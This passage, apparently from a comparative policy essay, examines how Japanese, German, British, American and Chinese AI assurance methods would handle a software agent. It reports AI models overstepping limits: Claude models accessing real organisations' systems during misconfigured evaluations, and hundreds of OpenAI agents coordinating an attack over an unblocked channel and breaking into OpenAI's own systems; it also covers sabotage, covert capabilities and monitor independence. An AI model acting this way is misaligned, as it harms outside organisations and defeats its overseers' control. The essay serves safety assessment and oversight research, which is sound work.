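A Fraunhofer assessor would start by asking what the agent is for. "It writes software for any customer" is too broad to test, for the reason Mock and colleagues give about foundation models. A better profile would describe an agent that replaces one wholesaler's ordering system, works on one codebase and uses six named tools. The assessor could then test whether the new system loses orders and whether an engineer can stop the agent halfway through. The wholesaler would probably learn more from this assessment than from any of the other four approaches.

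The assessment is valid only while the agent does what the profile describes. A profile of OpenAI's evaluation would have described isolated agents each working on one exercise, and would have been out of date within hours.

A profile can also be wrong from the start because of human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and Claude was connected to the open internet. An assessor who trusted the written description would have judged Claude's behaviour as if it had taken place in a simulation.

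Before the evaluation, an engineer can check for that kind of mistake in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside website from the agent's environment. Keeping the agent to its described job is harder, because the operator would have to restrict its tools, network addresses and running time, and call the assessor back whenever these changed.

The main problem is that the developer wants to sell an agent that can do almost anything. If assessing each use took 20 working days, 500 uses would take one assessor about 45 years. Assessors could group similar uses, but the broader each group was, the closer it would come to the description that was too broad to test.

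### British safety cases and the argument from inability

AMLAS doesn't suit an agent like this, but the developer could still write a safety case. Most early proposals for frontier model safety cases use an "inability argument", the claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case whose top claim is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The claim is supported by evidence that the system has not reached any of several "red lines", which are abilities that would make it dangerous. The sketch is only an illustration and comes with a warning that such a case might not be sound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for applying the same argument to cyberattacks.

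Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, set out what has to be true for the argument to work. For the danger that the software agent breaks into its developer's servers, the steps would be:

1. Specialists work out how an unrestricted agent could break in.
2. They design simpler test tasks that any agent able to break in could also do.
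3. The agent fails these tasks, even after training meant to help it succeed.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the agent has.
5. The agent stays this weak for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or its developers modify it.
6. The specialists are good enough at finding attacks, compared with the agent and its users.

This argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know what the agent would try to do. If the agent can't break into the servers, neither its intentions nor the quality of the safeguards matters.

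The Hugging Face case casts doubt on the third and sixth steps. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a thousand of them can do together. The agents also found a way to communicate that OpenAI's engineers had not blocked.

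After GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, OpenAI can no longer reasonably argue that the model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack.

### What METR gave Anthropic credit for

Anthropic's reports show how a developer uses this kind of argument as its models improve. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) judged that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, but did not consider this sufficient on its own. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment. For Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily for programming, Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to deceive was not great enough to invalidate the evidence about the model.

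Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a more elaborate argument, with eight claims about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the measures that would limit the damage if it failed. Anthropic is less sure of some of these. It thinks its measures would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a serious, general misalignment that nobody knew about.

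Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

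A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason for the low risk matters. Suppose the software agent tries to do something seriously harmful on one task in 100 and succeeds in one attempt in 1,000. It then causes serious harm on one task in 100,000. If the next version attempts harm just as often, under the same safeguards, but succeeds in half its attempts, it causes serious harm on one task in 200, a 500-fold increase.

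To bring the risk back to its old level by improving the agent's behaviour alone, the developer would have to reduce harmful attempts to one task in 50,000. Showing this by testing would take about 150,000 tasks, each lasting up to several days, without a single harmful attempt. The agent would also have to behave the same way during testing as it does otherwise.

As capability grows, the safety case has to rest on evidence about what the agent tries to do and how well safeguards stop it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence about what a model tries to do: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that put the model under pressure to look for bad behaviour. It also discusses the limits of each, including models' awareness that they are being tested. To show how well its safeguards work, a developer could report how often they stopped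 a capable agent that was trying to get past them. Neither kind of evidence would support a number as small as one in 50,000, and a developer that can't fill the gap with other evidence has a good reason to restrict the agent's access or delay its release.

Engineers in other industries could help to write these cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that frontier developers should borrow more from the methods of aerospace, nuclear and car safety. It works through a case about models that could help make weapons of mass destruction and might only pretend to share their developers' aims. Aircraft engineers have never had to test parts that might deceive them, so their methods will help more with the structure of the argument than with the evidence.

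### Whether experts can challenge the argument

Safety cases depend on independent challenge, which has worked at least once with a frontier developer. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models automating AI research. Anthropic then planned changes, which METR took into account in an updated review.

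However, the critics can only challenge what they see. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR expected better terms in future.

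The investigators at OpenAI saw far more, but they had a huge amount to read. Three people spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the company's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the attacking agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on the same day, according to Fortune (2026), and the investigators had not seen it beforehand.

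Outsiders who depend on an invitation also have a reason to be polite. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and took no payment. Its frankness makes the report more credible, but a less frank reviewer would face the same pressure.

The remedy would be to give qualified outsiders a lasting right to see the evidence, choose their questions and publish their answers. The computing alone would be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to understand roughly one week of one incident. A developer would also have to trust the outsiders with secrets that competitors and hostile governments want. Both burdens are still modest compared with the damage that an agent with access to a developer's own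 servers could do.

### America's self-set limit

Under NIST's framework, the software agent's developer would write down how much risk it accepts. Suppose it allows one break-in to an outside system per 100,000 tasks. OpenAI launched fewer than 100,000 agents in the July evaluation, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, so the rate would have been at least about 700 times that limit.

That comparison is less informative than it looks because the 700 failures were connected. One agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. A count taken a few days earlier might have shown a very good rate. A tolerance for agents that can communicate therefore needs to cover the largest single event as well as the average task.

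Even a well-chosen limit is useful only if the developer can tell when it has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR couldn't settle the question even after seeing a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The threshold is supposed to give a warning while the risk is still low, and it can't do that if people can't reliably tell whether it has been crossed.

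A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A developer may have good reasons to revise a limit as it learns more, but NIST's framework does not require it to tell the public.

The developer could improve its limit by defining it in terms an outsider can check and letting the outsider decide whether it has been crossed. Better incident records would also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

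The timing of the check could also change. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than checks on one model at its release. Periodic assessments would suit the software agent, which had access to the developer's servers for months before it went on sale.

An outside judge will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm could hold back a safe agent for weeks while the developer loses customers to a competitor with a looser limit. Only the developer that chose the stricter limit would bear this loss, which gives companies a strong reason to choose loose limits.

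### China's sampled answers

If the developer offered its agent to the public in China, assessors would sample 1,000 answers and check them for the 31 listed risks, such as insults and prohibited political content. They would learn little about whether the agent breaks into other people's computers, because a command that copies a stolen file can look just like one that copies any other file. The standard would not cover the agent's months of internal use or an evaluation like OpenAI's.

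Sampling works for a fault that turns up in one answer in ten, but serious incidents can be far rarer, as Anthropic's search for them shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases of unauthorised access, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

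If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 from that collection would have had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of including any of the incidents, so a service could have a qualified rate of 100% even after breaking into four organisations.

The Chinese authorities could fix the test by having assessors judge complete tasks, including every command and login, and by adding a short list of actions that would fail a model if any of them occurred even once. Developers would then have to search all their records instead of a sample.

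People couldn't do such a search alone, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 85 working years. AI models have to do most of the reading, and they may overlook or excuse the same things as the model under investigation. Claude reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models. At OpenAI, the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which, by Greenblatt's estimate, had produced about 5% of the activity in the attack. A model from another company would be more independent, but the developer would have to give a competitor its most sensitive records, including any customers' code in them.

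## Do the differences reflect national philosophies or different jobs?

Each approach breaks down on the software agent at a different assumption, and national character is a tempting explanation. On this view, Japan trusts careful engineering, Germany the inspector, Britain a good argument, America the company and China the state. For this to be more than a caricature, four premises have to be true:

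1. The five documents answer the same question.
2. Their answers differ.
3. Each document is typical of how its country checks AI.
4. The answers differ because people in the five countries disagree about what makes evidence trustworthy, and not because of, say, the legal powers of whoever wrote the document.

The second premise is true, since the pharmacy chatbot would get a safety level from AIST's method and a pass mark from China's. The third is doubtful even for Japan. AIST says in the foreword to its 2026 guideline on multimodal AI that the committee members contributed their personal views as engineers and do not represent their employers, so it would be odd to treat them as representing Japan.

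### Five documents, five jobs

The main objection is to the first premise. The documents help different people make different decisions.

| Document | Who uses it | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AIST's guideline | Engineers who build a component | What work the component needs |
| Fraunhofer catalog | Developers and assessors of one application | Whether the application is good enough for its use |
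| DSIT's guidance and roadmap | Companies that buy or sell assurance | What to check, and whom to trust to check it |
| NIST's framework | Managers in any organisation | How to handle AI risks and how much to accept |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers and assessors of public services | Whether a service is ready to open |

Suppose the vegetable company wrote all five kinds of document for its own use. They would differ because they had different jobs, not because the company had five philosophies. Its engineers would get a manual that covered training photographs at length, and its inspectors would get a checklist for examining a finished detector. The personnel department would describe the skills an inspector needs. The board's risk policy would contain no miss rate, because it would also have to cover the chatbot and the payroll software. If the company bought recipe assistants from 50 suppliers,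 it would give every assistant the same test with the same pass mark, to treat the suppliers equally.

Different jobs explain a good deal of the variation. Chinese officials have handled more than a thousand filings, so they need a test that different assessors can apply in roughly the same way. NIST was writing for banks, hospitals and factories at once and could not have picked one number for all of them.

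The objection doesn't explain why each government chose the job it did. The US could have required public chatbots to pass a test, and China could have issued only voluntary advice. Perhaps the choice of job reflects the national outlook. If so, a country's other documents on AI should show the same outlook.

### Different methods in one country

The differences often reflect different jobs rather than national philosophies. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may be sold. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist to read them. Abràmoff and colleagues reported its maker's trial of 900 patients that year. The trial's designers had decided in advance that the program must detect the disease in more than 85% of the patients who had it and correctly clear more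 than 82.5% of those who didn't. It achieved about 87% and 91%.

Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Either way, the company cannot choose its own risk tolerance and start selling. The US produced NIST's framework, but it is also willing to use pass marks when an agency has the legal power and the product has a narrow use.

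Japan has two well-known guidelines on nearly the same subject. The Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence-based Products and Services (QA4AI) published one in August 2020, with checklists under five headings: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation. AIST, which publishes the other, matches the first three to the internal qualities in its own guideline. It gives the last two no separate heading and expects teams to deal with them through the development process and their work with customers.

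*SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング*, by two engineers at the electronics company NEC (込山 and 向山, 2022), explains why those two headings matter. The quality of a learned system is hard to predict and agree on beforehand, and its accuracy can fall as conditions change. Customers therefore need to understand what they are buying, and developers need to be able to improve it quickly.

If snail shells turned up on the vegetable line, a reviewer using QA4AI's checklists would ask how fast the team could collect photographs of shells, retrain the detector and release it. The reviewer would also ask whether the factory's managers expected the detector to catch everything. A reviewer using AIST's guideline would be more likely to ask why the original analysis had left out shells.

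AIST attributes the difference to the intended readers. It wrote its guidelines for businesses that plan whole systems and manage them throughout their life cycles, and it considers QA4AI's guidelines useful for the engineers who build the models. Companies can use both sets of guidelines. The Japanese software company SmartHR listed both as references for a talk on testing products that contain language models, *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025). A working group of AIST's AI Quality Management Initiative also refers readers to QA4AI for criteria, but warns that some, such as ethics, are very hard to quantify.

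China also uses more than one method. In 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, as national standard GB/T 45081-2024. A Chinese company can therefore seek a certificate for how it manages AI, which doesn't depend on a qualified rate. It still needs a qualified rate of 90% on sampled answers before it opens a chatbot to the public. Even in GB/T 45654-2025, most of the 22 assessment items concern procedures and records.

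The third premise is therefore false for at least the US, Japan and China. Each uses several methods, and the document that represents it in this comparison describes only one of them.

### Which differences survive

Political scientists were studying national styles of regulation long before modern AI. *National Styles of Regulation* (Vogel, 1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the US. British officials tended to negotiate with companies and use their discretion, while American officials relied more on detailed rules and fought over them in court.

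The British half of this fits safety cases well, but the American half predicts almost the opposite of NIST's framework. Styles can also change. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel found that American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were often stricter than Europe's until about 1990, and that new European rules were often stricter after that. He attributed the change to shifts in public pressure, leading politicians' preferences and how policymakers assessed risk. Because a regulatory outlook can reverse within a few decades, it is a poor explanation for the details of an AI guideline.

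*The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011), a study of who writes international standards, found a more durable difference. In the US, many private organisations compete to write standards. Most European countries have a single national standards body, and these bodies are used to coordinating with each other, which gives Europeans an advantage in international committees. There is a similar contrast in AI, where NIST has to offer its drafts to a committee led by the private sector, while China's TC260 writes standards to support a regulator's filing system.

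Different jobs do not explain three of the differences. The first is the choice of which harms to test for. A filing test needs a list of failures, but the list does not have to start with subverting the socialist system, as China's does. Another country could keep the Chinese sample sizes and percentages and test for entirely different content.

Countries also differ in who can stop a release. The Chinese regulator can block a public chatbot from launching, while the British institute that tests frontier models can only publish its findings. This is a choice about state power, and two governments could choose differently even if they agreed completely about which evidence to trust.

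The British preference for setting a goal and asking the organisation to justify its methods seems the most like a national philosophy. It goes back at least to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, so it cannot have been a response to AI. But the method has spread beyond Britain. Since 2014, for example, the FDA has recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, submit a safety assurance case.

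The fourth premise is therefore mostly wrong. The surviving differences have more to do with law and politics than with rival theories of evidence.

### Engineers already share much of their vocabulary

Engineers from different countries have written standards together for years, which would be difficult if their national philosophies were far apart. One example is the ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE, which divides software quality into named characteristics such as reliability and security, and gives ways to measure them.

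*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019), by two researchers in Japan, one of them at the car-parts maker Denso, examines which of these measures still work for machine learning. Functional completeness, one of their examples, depends on how many specified functions are missing, which makes little sense for a pedestrian detector with one large function that works most of the time. They propose dividing the data by type of pedestrian and weather, then judging each part separately. The same step exposed the missed glass in sweetcorn in the German audit example. Kuwajima and Ishikawa also used the European Commission's ethics guidelines to decide what to add to SQuaRE, including the risk of unfair bias.

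The international standard that later adapted SQuaRE to AI, ISO/IEC 25059, has a similarly mixed background. Before the project began, Komiyama (込山), who led the international working group on SQuaRE, agreed with the project's leader, Adam Leon Smith, that the new standard would belong to the SQuaRE series and would give a reason for each departure from the existing quality model. The additions include robustness and the ability of people to intervene. An annex explains how a risk-based approach relates to a quality-based one, a contrast that might otherwise seem to separate NIST from AIST.

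AIST takes part in much of this work. According to its AI Quality Management Initiative, it supplies experts and editors to SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI, contributed to a technical report on AI and functional safety, observes the European committees' work, and has a memorandum of understanding with NIST. The head of Japan's national committee for SC 42 also sent NIST comments on the first draft of its risk framework (Sugimura, 2022, *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*). A national document may therefore contain ideas from other countries.

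### Europe's own quality standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard for this purpose, EN 18286, and adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Authorities therefore presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act and lists governance, life cycle control and documentation among its subjects.

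In a newsletter post, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith called an earlier draft of the European standard "home-grown" and pointed out that it uses "quality" to mean compliance. CEN's *prEN 18286* still takes international work into account, with annexes on how the draft corresponds to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows one of those standards should be able to reuse some of its procedures.

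EN 18286 is hard to assign to any one country. The convenor listed for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286:2026* (2026) is from Germany, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), published the draft in German and English. The UK has left the EU, but its national standards body, BSI (not the German cybersecurity office with the same initials), published the finished standard on 23 July, according to its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). A British company that sells recruitment software in Germany can now work from the same standard as its German competitors. For all of them, this management standard may matter more than a Fraunhofer assessment of the finished application, which weakens the view that inspection is the distinctively German approach.

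Outsiders may find it difficult to learn whose views shaped such a standard. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What a crosswalk maps

Where countries keep separate documents, officials and companies often connect them with a crosswalk, a table that puts the parts of one document beside the matching parts of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks between NIST's framework and guidance from Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and several ISO/IEC standards. NIST checks whether submitted crosswalks describe its own framework accurately, but it does not endorse the other document or confirm that either document fully covers the other.

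One crosswalk, which Microsoft provided, maps NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it lists NIST's item on matching risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance beside three planning clauses, including "AI risk assessment" and "AI risk treatment". A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can use the table to find records that it could reuse under NIST's framework, which saves work, especially if it sells in several countries.

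The matches can be loose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) matches NIST's framework with AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. It pairs NIST's call for organisation-wide risk policies with items that include a check that the values in a dataset are accurate. A company could pass that check on one dataset and have no risk policy.

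The names of quality characteristics can mislead in the same way. AIST's "upkeep" in operation sounds like maintainability in SQuaRE, but 込山 and 向山 treat it as specific to AI, because it includes preventing a model from getting worse when developers update it. They also find no SQuaRE equivalent for four of AIST's internal qualities, including the coverage and uniformity of datasets.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares NIST's framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. These government guidelines are much closer in purpose to NIST's framework than AIST's engineering guideline is. For 33 of the 39 topics, the crosswalk lists "No differences noted". Most of the other six differ only in emphasis. On retiring a system, for example, NIST stresses doing it safely, while the Japanese guidelines stress informing the people affected.

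This supports the objection about jobs, since two countries that wrote documents for a similar purpose produced similar documents. The support is modest because NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute had an interest in finding agreement, looked only for major conceptual differences, and warn in a footnote that other differences may exist.

### Why the test results do not carry over

Risk tolerance is one of the 33 topics without a noted difference, which means only that both documents cover it. A Japanese factory that tolerates one contaminated bag a year and an American factory that tolerates one a week would fit the same row.

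Shared definitions don't solve this either. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets out terms from both countries' documents, and NIST defines accuracy as, roughly, how close results are to the true values. Two laboratories can accept that definition and still get different results for the same detector.

Suppose the detector finds 99.5% of large glass fragments and 90% of small ones. A Japanese laboratory uses a test set in which 95% of the fragments are large, and reports that the detector finds 99% of the fragments. An American laboratory uses equal numbers of large and small fragments and reports about 95%. If the buyer requires 98%, the detector passes in Japan and fails in the US, though neither laboratory has made a mistake.

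The two laboratories might also count different things. If every contaminated bag contains two small fragments, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it will reject 99% of the bags. One laboratory could report 90% of fragments and the other 99% of bags for the same performance. ISO/IEC left exact measurements and thresholds out of its international guidance on evaluating AI quality, so the guidance would not settle which result is good enough.

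Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or certificates instead of repeating them. This requires far more than a crosswalk, because the countries have to agree on the test method and the pass mark and trust each other's laboratories. Article 39 of the AI Act makes this possible by allowing assessment bodies outside the EU to check systems under the Act, if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements. Those bodies would apply the EU's rules, so a foreign company could avoid a second assessor but would still have to meet a second set of requirements.

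Two countries could probably fully recognize each other's assessments of the vegetable detector by exchanging test bags and agreeing on the smallest fragment that matters. To do the same for a chatbot, China and the US would first have to agree on which answers count as failures.
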